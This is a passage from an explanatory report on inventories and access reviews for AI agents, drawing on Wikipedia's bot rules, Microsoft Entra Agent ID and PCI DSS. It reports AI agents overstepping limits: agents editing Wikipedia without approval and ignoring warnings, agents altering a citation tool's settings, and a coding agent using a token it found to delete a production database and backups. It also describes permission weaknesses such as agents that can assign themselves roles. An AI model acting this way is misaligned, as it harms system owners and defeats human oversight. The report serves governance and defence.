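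| AnomieBOT and CyberBot II, 2016 | A bug made CyberBot II delete parts of references, which AnomieBOT restored | CyberBot II's developer switched it off, fixed the bug and restarted it |
| Mathbot and several link-fixing bots | Their operators disagreed about which links belonged in lists of mathematics articles | After two months of debate, Mathbot followed the general rule and kept separate lists elsewhere |

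The operators wanted different things only in the last case. Their debate ran to 17,500 words and ended in a compromise that gave both sides much of what they wanted. In the other three cases, a message to the right person was enough to resolve the conflict.

Geiger and Halfaker found that Wikipedia's editors had already noticed and resolved every real conflict in the data, and argue that how a community resolves conflicts matters more than whether they occur. But the dispute between Mathbot and FrescoBot lasted two and a half years before anyone dealt with it. It did little harm, because both forms of the link look the same to readers. The dispute between AnomieBOT and CyberBot II, however, visibly affected articles. The two bots reverted each other 396 times on 15 pages, including 41 times on one page in four days.

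Mathbot and FrescoBot both worked as their developers intended, and neither task would have looked objectionable on its own. To spot the conflict, a reviewer would have had to know that one bot wrote links in exactly the form that the other removed. For a company, a short description such as "tidies up customer records" is therefore too vague, and the request needs to state which values the agent writes and in what format.

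### Finding conflicts in a log

An alarm based only on how often accounts undo each other's changes would mostly flag routine maintenance. Geiger and Halfaker found no general way to tell conflict from routine work using only the data Wikipedia records about each edit, and they needed to know each bot's purpose. In the sales company, an agent that marks customers as "on holiday" and another that removes the mark when they return would repeatedly undo each other's changes without doing anything wrong.

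The edit summaries gave them that purpose, but a developer writes a bot's summary in advance, and it can be wrong. While CyberBot II was deleting references, its summaries still described it as "rescuing" sources. Summaries from agents built on language models are likely to be worse, since the model may word each one differently, which makes patterns harder to match, and may leave out what matters, as many agents' final answers did in ClashBench. A company should therefore compare the log with the task that a person approved, not rely on the agent's own description.

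Counting reversals also misses some conflicts. Both studies looked for exact restorations of a whole page. For customer 4417, the Friday agent reset the discount to 5% but also changed the status to "contacted", so the record as a whole never returned to an earlier state. Comparing each field would have caught this conflict, but comparing whole records would not. Neither method would have found the faulty canary, because nobody undid anything there.

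A workable procedure would be to list the pairs of accounts that repeatedly reset the same field, look up each account's approved task, and have a person read a sample of the changes. This work is usually needed only once for each pair. Without a register of tasks, somebody has to work out each account's purpose from its behaviour, as the two researchers partly had to do for Wikipedia.

### Agents that did not ask for approval

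Wikipedia's editors have since had to apply these rules to agents built on language models. In early March 2026, an account called TomWikiAssist began writing articles about AI safety and related subjects. According to *TomWikiAssist*, a post on the blog The Wikipedian, volunteers who check new articles recognised the style of a language model and flagged the account on 6 March. The agent, which used Anthropic's Claude, then disclosed that it was an AI agent.

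An administrator blocked it because it had no approval. IBTimes UK's *Wikipedia Bans AI Agent for Spamming Articles* reports that volunteers at first accepted some of the agent's changes, and that the agent said it had chosen its own topics and no human had reviewed individual edits. ForkLog, a news site, quotes the administrator as saying that Wikipedia had been lucky because this agent was open about itself and others would not be. On 19 March editors reported another suspected agent that had ignored warnings, and that account was also blocked.

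A stricter rule on AI-written text took effect on 20 March. It bars AI from writing full articles but still allows limited uses such as copyediting and translation (Arora 2026, *Wikipedia bans AI-written content, bot hits back with angry blog posts*). An autonomous agent probably could not rely on the copyediting exception, because the bot policy already discourages unsupervised bots from correcting spelling and grammar, since the right correction often depends on context.

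The new rule covers the text, but identifying the editor is the harder problem. In a discussion that began in February, some editors argued that the existing rule on "bot-like editing" covers AI agents. Others replied that this rule targets speed and volume, and that an agent can edit as slowly as a person. For example, a limit of 20 edits a minute does not affect an agent that makes 20 a day. The Wikipedian notes that TomWikiAssist edited at a human pace.

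In October 2026 the Wikimedia Foundation reported a larger case in *OpenAI “rogue” agent activities found on Wikimedia projects* (2026), which attributes a number of edits to agents that the foundation believes OpenAI operated. Almost all were tests in practice areas called sandboxes, but a few changed the settings of a citation tool, and the foundation considers those potentially malicious. Nobody had asked for approval. The English edition's policy allows a very small number of test edits in sandboxes without approval, so the sandbox edits alone might not have broken it, but this exception doesn't cover the changes to the citation tool.

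The Wikimedia Foundation also reported millions of automated requests, which may have contributed to a partial outage of Wikidata's query service in May. OpenAI was reviewing the activity with the foundation and had not independently verified that link, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI agents allegedly tried to hack Wikipedia tools, flooded its systems*. The foundation expressed concern about the effort it took to investigate the activity and identify who was behind it. The foundation's chief product and technology officer, Selena Deckelmann, asked AI companies to at least make their systems easy for site owners to identify, according to Help Net Security's *Rogue OpenAI agents made unauthorized Wikipedia edits and millions of requests* (2026).

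A register only lists operators who choose to sign up. These cases also suggest that missing entries are hard to notice, because someone first has to realise that an account belongs to an agent. TomWikiAssist's writing style revealed that it was an agent, but a sales agent that changes a number in a discount field leaves no such clue.

### What a company can copy

A company could adopt the public log, the named operator and the approval of each task without much difficulty. Most business systems already keep a log, but often only administrators can read it, so the sponsors of two agents may have no way to see each other's changes. Commercial registers such as Microsoft Entra Agent ID already assign each agent a sponsor. Wikipedia also publishes a description of each bot's task, and a company that did the same would let sponsors discover each other's agents.

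Approval for each task needs some adjustment for AI agents, because nobody can describe an agent's behaviour as exactly as a conventional bot's. The request should list the fields the agent may change and the irreversible actions, and the company should set the agent's permissions to match. Wikipedia mostly relies on operators to keep their bots to the approved task, since the software would let a bot edit pages far outside it.

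Wikipedia's rule for abandoned bots would also need to be stricter. A bot loses its approval for inactivity only if both it and its operator have been inactive for two years. The rule doesn't cover a bot that keeps running after its operator has left, which is the kind of orphaned agent that Microsoft describes. The policy is better for bots with administrator rights, which normally lose those rights at the same time as their operator, unless the operator gave them up voluntarily in uncontroversial circumstances.

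Wikipedia's volunteers are much harder to copy. Many people watch its pages because they care about the subject, and they found most of the real conflicts, sometimes after years. Few employees would review changes to customer records in their spare time, so a company has to assign someone to do it or rely on checks in the shared system, such as version numbers and field ownership.

Wikipedia also keeps every version of every page, so an editor can restore a damaged article with a few clicks. Its community can therefore tolerate two bots making conflicting edits for a while. A company that keeps old versions of a customer record can restore it, but it can't recall an email with the wrong price. Agents need a check before they take actions like that, and Wikipedia's lenient approach mainly suits changes that are easy to undo.

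A company can refuse to create a machine account until somebody has approved the agent's task, whereas Wikipedia lets almost anyone edit and can only block an unapproved agent afterwards. But an agent that uses a person's login, as the Friday agent does, would get past the company's check, much as TomWikiAssist got past Wikipedia's by editing from an ordinary user account.

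## Microsoft Entra Agent ID: an inventory in which every agent has a sponsor

A company that wants a register of its agents, like Wikipedia's register of bots, usually starts with its identity directory, which records the company's accounts and confirms who is using each one. When an employee opens the customer database, the database sends her to the directory, which checks her password and returns a token with her name and often the groups she belongs to. If she leaves, an administrator can shut her out of every application that relies on the directory by disabling one account. Microsoft Entra ID, formerly Azure Active Directory, is the directory for companies that use Microsoft's cloud services.

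Directories have long held machine accounts, but an agent's account looked much like a backup script's and could exist without a responsible person. Entra Agent ID adds accounts made for agents and requires a sponsor for each. KBY Technologies' *Copilot Studio Entra Agent ID* (2026) reports that every new agent built in Copilot Studio now gets such an account and that administrators cannot opt out, although Microsoft's own pages give conflicting start dates of May and July. The main inventory is now the registry in Agent 365, Microsoft's product for managing agents. Microsoft (2026) reports that companies have registered more than 50 million agents there since May. That total covers all customers, so it does not show what share of any one company's agents is registered.

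### Blueprints and the agents made from them

An agent identity is the account an agent uses to sign in. A company creates it from a blueprint, a template for agents of one kind. The blueprint holds the secret or certificate that proves who is calling, and the agent identity holds the permissions. To change something, the agent's software signs in with the blueprint's credential, obtains a token for one agent identity, and exchanges that token for one that the target system accepts. An agent that needs a mailbox or a place in Teams, Microsoft's chat program, can also have a second account, called an agent user, that works much like an employee's account.

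*Surfing the AI Wave* (Simons, 2025) describes the appeal of blueprints from Microsoft's side: an administrator approves a blueprint once, every agent made from it inherits its settings, and disabling the blueprint stops them all.

The same convenience produces write overlaps. Suppose the sales company makes the quote agent and the Friday agent from one "sales assistant" blueprint. Each has its own identity, so they can be told apart in the log, but the write permissions they inherit from the blueprint are identical. In a June 2026 analysis of Agent ID, Compass Security, a company that tests systems for weaknesses, warned that anyone who obtains a blueprint's credential may be able to act as every agent made from it. It also found that a blueprint can always create more agents, even when neither Microsoft's portal nor its programming interface lists that permission. One approval can cover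 agents that don't exist yet, whereas Wikipedia's policy requires approval for each task.

### Owner, sponsor and manager

In its documentation, Microsoft divides responsibility for an agent among three roles.

| | Owner | Sponsor | Manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual holder | a developer or IT specialist | a team lead or product manager who knows why the agent exists | the person above the agent in the company hierarchy |
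| Duties | settings and credentials | deciding whether the agent is still needed, justifying its access, judging its behaviour in an incident | requesting access for the agent's user account |
| Who can hold the role | people and programs | people and some kinds of group | people |
| Required? | no | yes, for every new blueprint and agent identity | no |
| Can disable the agent? | yes | yes | no |
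| Can switch it back on? | yes | no | no |

Entra's "owner" is therefore the agent's technical administrator, and can be another program. This role is unrelated to the system owner. Entra's sponsor is similar to the sponsor in the sales company, where the operations lead sponsors the quote agent and the sales manager sponsors the Friday agent.

*Agent Owners Sponsors Managers* (2026), a page that tracks changes to Microsoft's documentation, records that sponsors lost the power to enable agents in September 2026. They can still disable them, but a sponsor who does so by mistake now needs an owner or administrator to reverse it. Being able to stop an agent at once is useful in a collision, but sponsors can stop only their own agents. When the customer complains about two prices, the operations lead can switch off the quote agent but still has to find somebody to deal with the Friday agent.

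If a user creates an agent through an application and names no sponsor, Entra makes that user the sponsor. It does not do this for administrators with an Agent ID role, because they would become responsible for agents they know little about. A program that creates agents without a user has to name the sponsor itself. Compass needed only a valid user name from the organisation to meet this requirement. The rule ensures that each new agent has a named sponsor, but not that the sponsor understands the agent or has agreed to answer for it.

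An agent can have up to 100 sponsors, at most five of them groups, and every member of a sponsoring group has a sponsor's rights. A group can still sponsor the agent after any one person leaves. But in a group of forty, there may well be nobody who feels obliged to reply when another team asks what the agent does.

Microsoft's documentation is inconsistent about what happens when a sponsor leaves. Microsoft writes in its governance overview that Entra automatically transfers the sponsorship to the sponsor's manager, but a more detailed page lists the transfer as a task that an administrator has to select in a workflow for employees who move or leave. According to Simform, a consultancy, the transfer works only if the company has set up such a workflow and filled in the departing employee's manager field. Otherwise the agent keeps a sponsor whose account no longer works and becomes the kind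 of orphaned agent Microsoft warns about. Even if the transfer works, the manager who takes over the Friday agent may never have seen it.

Entra handles temporary access more strictly. A sponsor can request an access package, a bundle of permissions that can have an end date, and Entra notifies the sponsor as the date approaches. If the sponsor is absent or does nothing, the agent loses the access instead of keeping it. This applies only to permissions granted through a package with an end date.

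### Where an agent's permissions sit

Each agent identity's entry lists its name, description, status, owners, sponsors, granted permissions and sign-in logs. According to Microsoft, anyone with an ordinary Entra account can view it. This is an advantage over the logs of most business systems, because the operations lead could look up what the sales manager has built without asking an administrator.

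However, the entry may not list all of an agent's permissions. Most of them are for Microsoft Graph, the interface through which programs access mail, files, calendars and the directory itself, and Compass found that they can be stored in several places.

| Where the permission sits | When it takes effect | Where an administrator has to look |
|---|---|---|
| Declared on the blueprint as something its agents need | only after an administrator consents | the blueprint |
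| Inherited | when the blueprint allows it and an administrator has consented to it | the blueprint and its local record in the company's directory |
| Assigned directly | at once | the agent identity |
| Directory roles and group memberships | at once | roles and groups in Entra |
| Roles in Azure, Microsoft's cloud | at once | the permissions of each cloud resource |
| Rights in Exchange, Teams or another company's application | at once | each of those products |

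When a program lists an agent identity, inherited permissions do not appear directly. To calculate them, an administrator has to compare two lists:

Inherited(a) = Allowed(blueprint) ∩ Consented(blueprint principal).

The blueprint principal in the table is the record that represents the blueprint within one organisation. If the blueprint allows its agents to inherit permissions to read mail and edit files, and an administrator has consented to editing files and reading calendars, the agents inherit only the permission to edit files, which is one part of W_inherited(a).

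A blueprint can also pass on to its agents every permission it has for one service, including any that an administrator grants it later. Suppose twelve agents share such a blueprint, and one of them needs to edit the company's shared documents. The administrator grants that permission on the blueprint's record, and all twelve agents can now edit the documents. This creates a new write overlap between every two agents, or 66 pairs (12 × 11 ÷ 2), but no agent's own entry changes. Microsoft recommends starting with a list of named permissions instead.

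Azure roles are another large gap. Compass found no restrictions on the Azure roles an agent identity can hold, including owner, which here has yet another meaning: a role that gives full control over a cloud resource. An agent with no Graph permissions could therefore have the right to delete a database server.

Microsoft blocks some permissions for agents, but Entra accepted 944 of the 1,041 that Compass tried to assign across 79 services. Compass classed six of the accepted Graph permissions as dangerous. One of them lets an agent assign administrative roles, so an agent with that permission could change its own write access or another agent's after the inventory is complete. The administrator rights in Anthropic's migration test created the same problem. Compass did its research in about two weeks and warns that Microsoft is changing the product quickly, so the counts may already be out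 of date.

### Which agents can change customer 4417?

A system owner needs to know which agents can change a given record and who sponsors them. Once someone has the agents' names, it is easy to look up their sponsors in Entra, but Entra alone can't show which agents can change the record. A directory permission usually covers a whole class of objects, such as all the files a user can open. The rules about who may edit which customer records, and which fields, are stored in the customer database.

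ITWeb's *Every agent is a database user*, an opinion piece by a practitioner, calls the registry the easy part. A database treats an agent like any other login, and what that login can change depends on permissions someone granted, often years earlier and for another purpose. According to Cloud Security Alliance figures cited in the article, half of organisations cannot say who owns their AI or agent identities.

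An administrator who wants the answer therefore has to join two lists:

1. Take from the database every account that can edit customer 4417, counting rights that come through groups and roles.
2. Look up in the inventory which agents act through each account.
3. Read off the sponsor of each agent.

At the sales company, the result might look like this.

| Account that can edit customer 4417 | Agent found in the inventory | Sponsor |
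|---|---|---|
| the quote agent's machine account | quote agent | operations lead |
| the sales manager's login | none, since the login belongs to a person | none |
| the billing application's account | none, though any agent may work through the application | none |

The join returns the quote agent but not the Friday agent, which runs on the manager's login. If the inventory also recorded borrowed logins, the second row would include the Friday agent, with the sales manager as its sponsor. Filling the third row requires another list, from the billing application, of the agents that can give it instructions.

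The join also needs a common key, because the same agent can have different names in the directory and the database. If the database accepts Entra accounts, Entra's identifier can serve as the key. Older databases often have their own user names, in which case someone has to record by hand which name belongs to which agent.

### What current tools can do

Several Microsoft features come close to showing which agents have overlapping write permissions. One is a map of all agents, which administrators can filter by data source to find those connected to a particular source. The map does not seem to separate agents that write from agents that only read.

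Defender, Microsoft's security product, goes further for local agents, which run on employees' computers. Microsoft (2026) announced that from June it would link each local agent to its device, the accounts it uses and the cloud resources those accounts can reach. One of its examples is an agent with no cloud permissions of its own that inherits all those of the account it runs under. Administrators can query these connections in a graph that has a general function for listing the routes to a given resource. An administrator who can write such a query could probably find the local agents that reach a particular cloud database. However, the description covers access only to whole resources, not to individual customer records inside them.

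Gerke's *Microsoft verschärft die Identitätskontrolle* describes Entra's new drift detection as a daily report of differences between the permissions an administrator intended and those actually granted. Two agents whose permissions both match the plan would not appear in it, however much those permissions overlap, because the report does not compare one agent's plan with the other's.

Other companies have built parts of the missing view. Rencore's inventory, which draws on Microsoft's records, shows an administrator every agent that declares or holds a given permission, or every agent that reads from a given data source. SpecterOps' *Introducing Attack Path Management for Entra Agents in BloodHound Enterprise* (2026) presents a tool that connects Agent ID, Copilot Studio and Microsoft's workflow product with the rest of the directory. SpecterOps says existing security tools rarely analyse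 them together. The tool looks for routes an attacker could take, but if an attacker could change a database through an agent, the agent could also change it by accident.

Of the rival registries, Oleria's comes closest to answering the question, if its claims hold. In a press release, Oleria (2026) claims to record permissions down to each resource, including what each identity has, what it actually uses, and any access an agent borrows from a person or a shared account. These claims have not been independently tested. Okta, which competes with Entra as a directory, bases its guidance in *AI Agents at Work 2026* (2026) on three questions: where a company's agents are, what they can connect to and what they can do. All three start from the agents, but a system owner starts with a database and doesn't know which agents to ask about.

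### Agents outside the directory

A join can find only agents in the inventory. Until recently, the inventory had a large gap for agents on other companies' platforms. In November 2026 Microsoft announced that agents from Salesforce, Google, Amazon, Anthropic, OpenAI and several others would automatically receive an Entra Agent ID once an administrator connected the platform. The feature is in preview, and the rollout was due to finish in December.

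A connected agent's record includes what it is, where it was created, who owns it and which tools it uses, which is enough to find a sponsor. But the agent may not sign in with its Entra identity when it changes something. For example, an agent inside Salesforce that edits Salesforce's own records may not need a token from Entra, so its write access would remain in Salesforce's permission list.

Some agents on Microsoft's own platforms are also hard to identify. In Foundry, Microsoft's developer platform, all unpublished agents in a project share one identity, and each gets its own only when published. Several agents therefore look like one during development, when people tend to grant broad permissions. KBY notes that Copilot Studio agents from before May 2026 may still use an older type of account, and Microsoft began to offer a gradual migration in August.

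Agents that run on an employee's credentials are the hardest to find. Help Net Security's *AI agents inherit employee access, and nobody’s watching how they use it* reports figures from Nudge Security, a company that sells tools for finding such agents. Among organisations with at least one agent, the median had seven, and about 44% had more than ten. The agents ran on 15 platforms, and more than half of these organisations had agents on two or more.

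The Friday agent fits Nudge's description of such agents. These agents get no accounts of their own, so the directory has nothing new to manage. They also run inside the platforms, not on company computers, so tools that monitor computers miss them too. If the manager changes jobs within the company, the Friday agent's access may stay the same.

The numbers come from Nudge's customers, who may be more worried about agents than other companies, or have more of them. They exclude organisations with no agents and count only the agents that Nudge's tool detected. The article says that agents "often" use an employee's access but gives no percentage. Still, seven agents make only 21 pairs, which a person with the list could probably check in an afternoon. For a typical organisation in this sample, finding the agents seems harder than comparing them.

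Other vendors report similar gaps. Help Net Security's *In 2027, “the agent did it” stops being an excuse* (2026) cites research by SailPoint, which sells identity software, in which 79% of enterprises had agents in production and 2% had identity controls designed for them. Oleria says it found more than 3,300 non-human identities at one US state agency, 97% of them with no owner on record. That total includes ordinary machine accounts as well as agents, so it shows the state of the records when agents are introduced, not the number of agents.

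Stricter rules in the directory can also make the inventory worse. Microsoft warns that blocking all agent identities can push teams towards older account types that are harder to recognise as agents. A sales manager whose request takes three weeks has a similar incentive to use her own login.

### What the inventory has to contain

A company can use an inventory that lists only agents and sponsors to find out whom to call after a collision, but the inventory needs more fields to help the company find an overlap beforehand. The right-hand column describes Microsoft's products as documented in late 2026.

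| Field | Why it matters for overlaps | In Microsoft's inventory? |
|---|---|---|
| Task, with the values the agent writes and their format | separates two agents that cooperate from two that undo each other's work | a free-text description |
| Sponsor, and a substitute | someone can explain the agent and stop it | yes, though the substitute is optional |
| Platform, and the agent's name there | the same agent may appear twice | yes |
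| Every login the agent uses, including those of employees and applications | finds agents that hide behind a person's name | its own identity, and for local agents the accounts they use |
| Its user name in each shared system | allows the join with that system's permission list | only where the system uses Entra accounts |
| Objects and fields it can change, apart from those it can only read | two agents that only read a field cannot overwrite it | names of permissions and data sources |
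| Source of each right: own, inherited or borrowed | shows whether a change elsewhere can widen the agent's access | inherited rights are on the blueprint |
| Actions that nobody can undo | sending an email or a refund twice does lasting harm | no separate field |
| End date of each right | old overlaps disappear without a decision | for access packages |
| Who decides when two writers disagree | turns an unowned overlap into an owned one | no |

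An inventory has to record write access based on what a credential allows, not its intended purpose. ITWeb reports that in April 2026 a start-up's coding agent found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the production database and its backups in nine seconds. The token was meant for managing web addresses, but the hosting platform offered no way to limit its permissions, so it allowed everything. An inventory based on the token's purpose would have shown only that the agent could change web addresses.

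If a company can't maintain all these fields, it should probably complete the logins first, because without them the join returns people and applications instead of agents. The name of the person who decides between writers should be recorded with the shared object, not with each agent, because if the operations lead and the sales manager each fill in that field for their own agent, both will probably write their own name.

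## Access reviews of machine accounts: the payment-card rule PCI DSS

An inventory goes out of date whenever somebody widens a permission, or finishes with an agent and leaves its access in place. Companies usually correct this with access reviews, periodic checks in which a named person confirms or removes existing access. A typical review has five steps:

1. An administrator exports a list of the accounts on a system and what each may do. One line might read: quote agent's account, customer database, may edit status and discount, approved on 3 March, last used yesterday.
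2. The administrator sends each line to a reviewer, usually an employee's manager or an agent's sponsor.
3. The reviewer decides whether to keep, reduce or remove each right.
4. The administrator makes the changes.
5. The company files the list, the decisions, the reviewer's name and the date, so that an auditor can check them.

The payments industry has an unusually exact rule for access reviews of machine accounts. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024), known as PCI DSS, applies to businesses that handle payment cards. Card companies and banks impose it by contract, so it is binding even though it is not a law.

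### What the standard requires

The current version of PCI DSS, 4.0.1, dates from June 2024. It has one rule for people's accounts and another for machine accounts, which it calls application and system accounts.

| | People's accounts (requirement 7.2.4) | Machine accounts (requirement 7.2.5.1) |
|---|---|---|
| How often | at least once every six months | at an interval the company sets in its own risk analysis |
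| What the reviewer checks | access still suits the person's job | access "remains appropriate for the function being performed" |
| If access is inappropriate | the company has to address it | the company has to address it |
| Sign-off | management acknowledges that access remains appropriate | management acknowledges that access remains appropriate |
| Mandatory | after 31 March 2025 | after 31 March 2025 |

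A company can therefore review its machine accounts less often than its staff accounts if its written risk analysis supports the interval. The auditor reads that analysis, interviews the managers responsible and examines the documented results of past reviews.

PCI DSS defines application and system accounts as accounts that run processes or perform tasks, and that individuals don't typically use. An agent's own account fits that description. Delinea, which sells access-management software, interprets the standard the same way in its blog post *PCI DSS 4.0.1 and identity security compliance*. Revilla, the founder of the payment-software project jPOS, complains in a post written with an AI assistant that the standard doesn't address agents. Both can be right, because the definition depends on what an account does, not on what kind of software uses it.

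But an agent without its own account gets a different kind of review, or none.

| How the agent gets access | What the reviewer's list contains | Review interval | What the reviewer can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own machine account | a line for the agent | set by the company | little, if the line names the agent |
| An employee's login | a line for the employee | at least every six months | the agent itself |
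| A key that several agents share | one line for the key or its application | set by the company | how many agents use the key |

The Friday agent runs on the sales manager's login, so PCI DSS would require someone to review its access at least twice a year, possibly more often than the quote agent's. The reviewer would check whether a sales manager needs to edit customer records, and a sales manager does.

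Another PCI DSS rule might expose the Friday agent by accident. It requires multi-factor login (a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone) for most access to systems with card data. The rule exempts machine accounts that perform automated functions, but generally not employees' logins. An agent that uses an employee's login may get stuck until the employee enters a code, which gives its builder a reason to request a proper account.

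PCI DSS applies only to systems that store, process or transmit card data, and to systems with unrestricted connections to them. The sales company's billing system may well be covered, but its customer database probably isn't unless it contains card numbers. The company could still use the same procedure for both.

### Rows and columns

Suppose the sales company has four agents, each with a sponsor who takes reviews seriously. The table shows what each agent can change.

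| Agent (sponsor) | Customer database | Outgoing email | Billing system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quote agent (operations lead) | status, discount | follow-ups on quotes | |
| Friday agent (sales manager) | every field | follow-ups on open deals | |
| Billing agent (finance lead) | payment status | invoices | invoices, payments |
| Clean-up agent (data manager) | deletes inactive customers | | |

The operations lead receives the top row. The quote agent follows up on quotes, so it has to change a customer's status and discount and send emails. She correctly approves all of these permissions. The other three sponsors also find a reason for every entry in their own rows and approve them, and the company files four completed reviews.

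Reading down the customer database column instead shows that four agents can change the same records. Two of them can set a discount, and one can delete a customer the other three are still working with. The email column lists three agents that may write to the same person in the same week.

The operations lead could not have found this by being more careful. For an object *o*, such as the discount field of customer 4417, let n(o) be the number of agents that can change it. A sponsor's review checks whether *o* belongs in W(a) for one agent *a*. The write overlap exists when

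n(o) ≥ 2,

and no single row contains n(o). The quote agent's row would be exactly the same if the Friday agent did not exist.

A strict sponsor reduces the overlap. A sales manager who considered each field separately would remove the Friday agent's right to edit discounts, which it doesn't need. But both agents need to change the status and send emails, so some overlap would remain even if both reviews were perfect.

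PCI DSS comes close to recommending a review of every account that can change a given object. Its guidance on people's accounts suggests appointing "data owners", who manage and monitor access to the data related to their job and could request a list of every account that can change it. But in the example that follows, managers review their team's access monthly and senior managers review their group's access quarterly, so the reviews are organized by account rather than by data. The suggestion is optional, and the guidance on machine accounts does not repeat it. None of the audit steps for either rule involves checking whether two accounts can change the same object, so a company could pass without removing any overlaps.

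The standard was written to stop thieves, and according to its guidance, malicious users may exploit excessive rights. The quote agent's rights are not excessive and cause trouble only in combination with another writer's, so a second review by the system owner is necessary. For each field with more than one writer, the owner should either remove write access for all but one or record which writer prevails and who settles disputes.

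A company might try to avoid the extra review by adding a line to each sponsor's list, such as "three other agents can change this record". This would take little effort and is well worth doing, because it gives sponsors a reason to contact one another. But the operations lead and the sales manager may each conclude that the other's agent should give way, and neither has authority over the other. The system owner then has to decide, or pass the question to someone who can.

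### What it costs as agents multiply

The table has the same entries whether people read it by row or by column, so making the list takes no extra work, but comparing the writers does. A system with n writers has n(n − 1)/2 pairs to compare. If each comparison takes two minutes, the total is n(n − 1) minutes, which grows quickly as writers are added.

| Writers on the system | Pairs | Time to compare all of them | Time to compare one new writer with the rest |
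|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 20 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 20 | 190 | 6 hours 20 minutes | 40 minutes |
| 100 | 4,950 | 165 hours | 3 hours 20 minutes |

No system owner will spend 165 hours on this twice a year. The right-hand column is more manageable, which is a reason to do most of the comparison when an agent first asks for access. Later reviews then only need to cover pairs in which something has changed.

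Software can also find the overlaps, so the owner only has to judge them. If nine of the database's 60 fields have more than one writer, the owner makes nine decisions, however many agents there are. The list can get too long when agents have broad rights, because a single account that can edit every field, like the Friday agent's, adds every field that has another writer. Identical copies of one agent can share a decision, though somebody still has to decide how the copies divide the work.

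A column review also has the same limits as any comparison of write access. It shows the billing application instead of the agents that work through it, and it would have missed the faulty canary. It depends on task descriptions as precise as those Wikipedia asks of its bot operators.

### How carefully reviewers check

The procedure depends on the reviewer thinking about each line. *The Microsoft Entra agent for smarter access governance* (Bawa, 2025) describes reviews as "often a checkbox exercise" in which reviewers get long lists of users and rights with little context and approve everything. Bawa is a product manager at Microsoft who was announcing a remedy, and the post gives no figures for how often this happens. The description is still plausible, because a manager who spends 20 seconds on each of 300 lines needs an hour and forty minutes. Managers also have a reason to approve by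 default, since a wrong removal brings complaints while a wrong approval has no visible consequence that day.

The remedy is the Access Review Agent, which Microsoft released as a public preview in September 2025. It checks when people last signed in, whether they have moved between groups of colleagues, which rights they haven't used and which access looks unusual. It then recommends a decision on each item in Teams, where the reviewer can ask it questions. The reviewer makes the final decision. In Bawa's example, a finance manager at a fictional company quickly sees which users no longer need a system.

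Such help could make row reviews much less tedious. But each of those signals concerns one person's access, and none shows whether two accounts can change the same object. Comparing people with their peers might even hide overlaps. If ten sales agents can all edit discounts, an eleventh with the same permission looks normal, although it adds ten new overlapping pairs. Bawa's post discusses human users throughout, and peer comparison may work less well for agents, which have no job title and may have no obvious peers.

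A system owner who receives a list of 190 pairs of agent names will probably rubber-stamp it too. A list of nine fields, each with its writers and their tasks, is short enough to review carefully.

### Access that outlives the task

Reviews are supposed to catch access that nobody needs any more. Two sets of figures, both from firms that sell products in this area, suggest that companies with agents have a lot of it.

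Help Net Security's *AI agents keep access to company data after their work is done* reports a 2026 Delinea survey in which 42% of IT and security leaders said they had no automatic way to remove an AI tool's access when a session ended. Some organisations revoke access on a schedule, some leave it until an audit, and some rely on employees to disconnect their tools. Such companies depend on access reviews, because nothing else reliably removes the access. Only 36% could always trace an AI tool's access to sensitive data back to the person who had authorised it, so many reviewers may not know whom to ask.

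Delinea also found that companies use a person's existing permissions to limit what an agent can do. This limit is weak if the person has accumulated permissions over years in several roles. For example, an agent that a manager launches today can have write access from a role she left in 2019.

The survey measures what respondents believe about their companies, and the article gives no sample size. Arrakis Security, which monitors agents, instead examined thousands of agents in its customers' live systems over 12 weeks. According to Help Net Security's *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data*, about 76% of the enabled agents had not run in the past 60 days, and 44% had not run in the past 180 days. The idle agents' stored logins and connections remained in place. Tal Baron, the chief executive of Arrakis, says "nobody removes anything, because in most companies nobody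 owns it".

A dormant agent can't overwrite anything while it is idle, but about a quarter of the dormant agents would start in response to an unsigned web request from outside the company. An agent last used in spring could therefore start editing customer records in autumn without anyone at the company deciding to run it, and the sponsors of newer agents would have no reason to expect its edits.

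### Agents that only look unused

Arrakis counted inactivity from an agent's last recorded run, and the article notes that some agents run weekly, monthly or quarterly. Suppose a company considers an agent unused after L days without a run. An agent that runs every P days, with P greater than L, then appears unused for a share of the time equal to

1 − L/P.

With a 60-day limit, a quarterly agent (P = 91) looks unused about a third of the time and an annual one about 84% of the time. So the 76% must include both abandoned agents and agents that run infrequently. But quarterly schedules can't explain the 44% that had been idle for 180 days, and few companies are likely to have that many annual agents.

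Suppose the clean-up agent runs once a quarter. A reviewer who sees that it last ran eleven weeks ago may remove its access, and nobody notices until old records pile up. Or the reviewer may leave its access in place but ignore the agent when looking for overlaps, because it seems inactive. The second mistake is worse, because the agent's next run deletes customer records.

PCI DSS could cause the same trouble, because it requires companies to remove or disable inactive user accounts within 90 days. The rule refers to user accounts, but an introductory note extends the whole chapter to machine accounts unless a requirement states otherwise, so companies may reasonably disagree about whether it covers an agent. Because a quarter lasts 90 to 92 days, a company that applied the rule strictly to an agent that runs once a quarter would disable its account just before most of its runs.

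Sign-in dates don't show whether an agent that borrows a person's login is still running. The sales manager signs in every morning, so a report of inactive accounts would not list her account even if the Friday agent had not run for a year.

The inventory should therefore record how often each agent is meant to run, and the reviewer should compare its last run with that schedule. If an agent is a week overdue, the reviewer should ask its sponsor why. If nobody answers, the safest course is to disable the account, which an administrator can reverse in a minute, and to delete it only after one more full cycle.

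Removing dormant agents also makes column reviews practical. If 15 of 20 writers are abandoned, about the share that Arrakis found idle for 60 days, the number of writer pairs falls from 190 to 10. If three of the 15 are seasonal and have to stay, 28 pairs remain.

### Official guidance on agents' access

In May 2026 six national cyber-security agencies, from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, published joint advice on AI agents. CISA (2026), one of the two American agencies involved, announced it on 1 May. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) contains several recommendations that bear on reviews:

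- Keep a trusted registry of agents, compare it periodically with the agents that are really running, and deny access to any agent that is missing from it.
- Log changes to identities and privileges, and audit them regularly for drift and misconfiguration.
- Give each agent its own identity and the least access its task requires.
- Prohibit agents from changing their own privileges.

The agencies also describe a company that checks a procurement agent's permissions only when it deploys the agent. Other agents come to rely on the agent's output, and an attacker who gets into one of its minor tools gains the agent's rights to change contracts and approve payments. A periodic review might have caught the excess rights before the attack.

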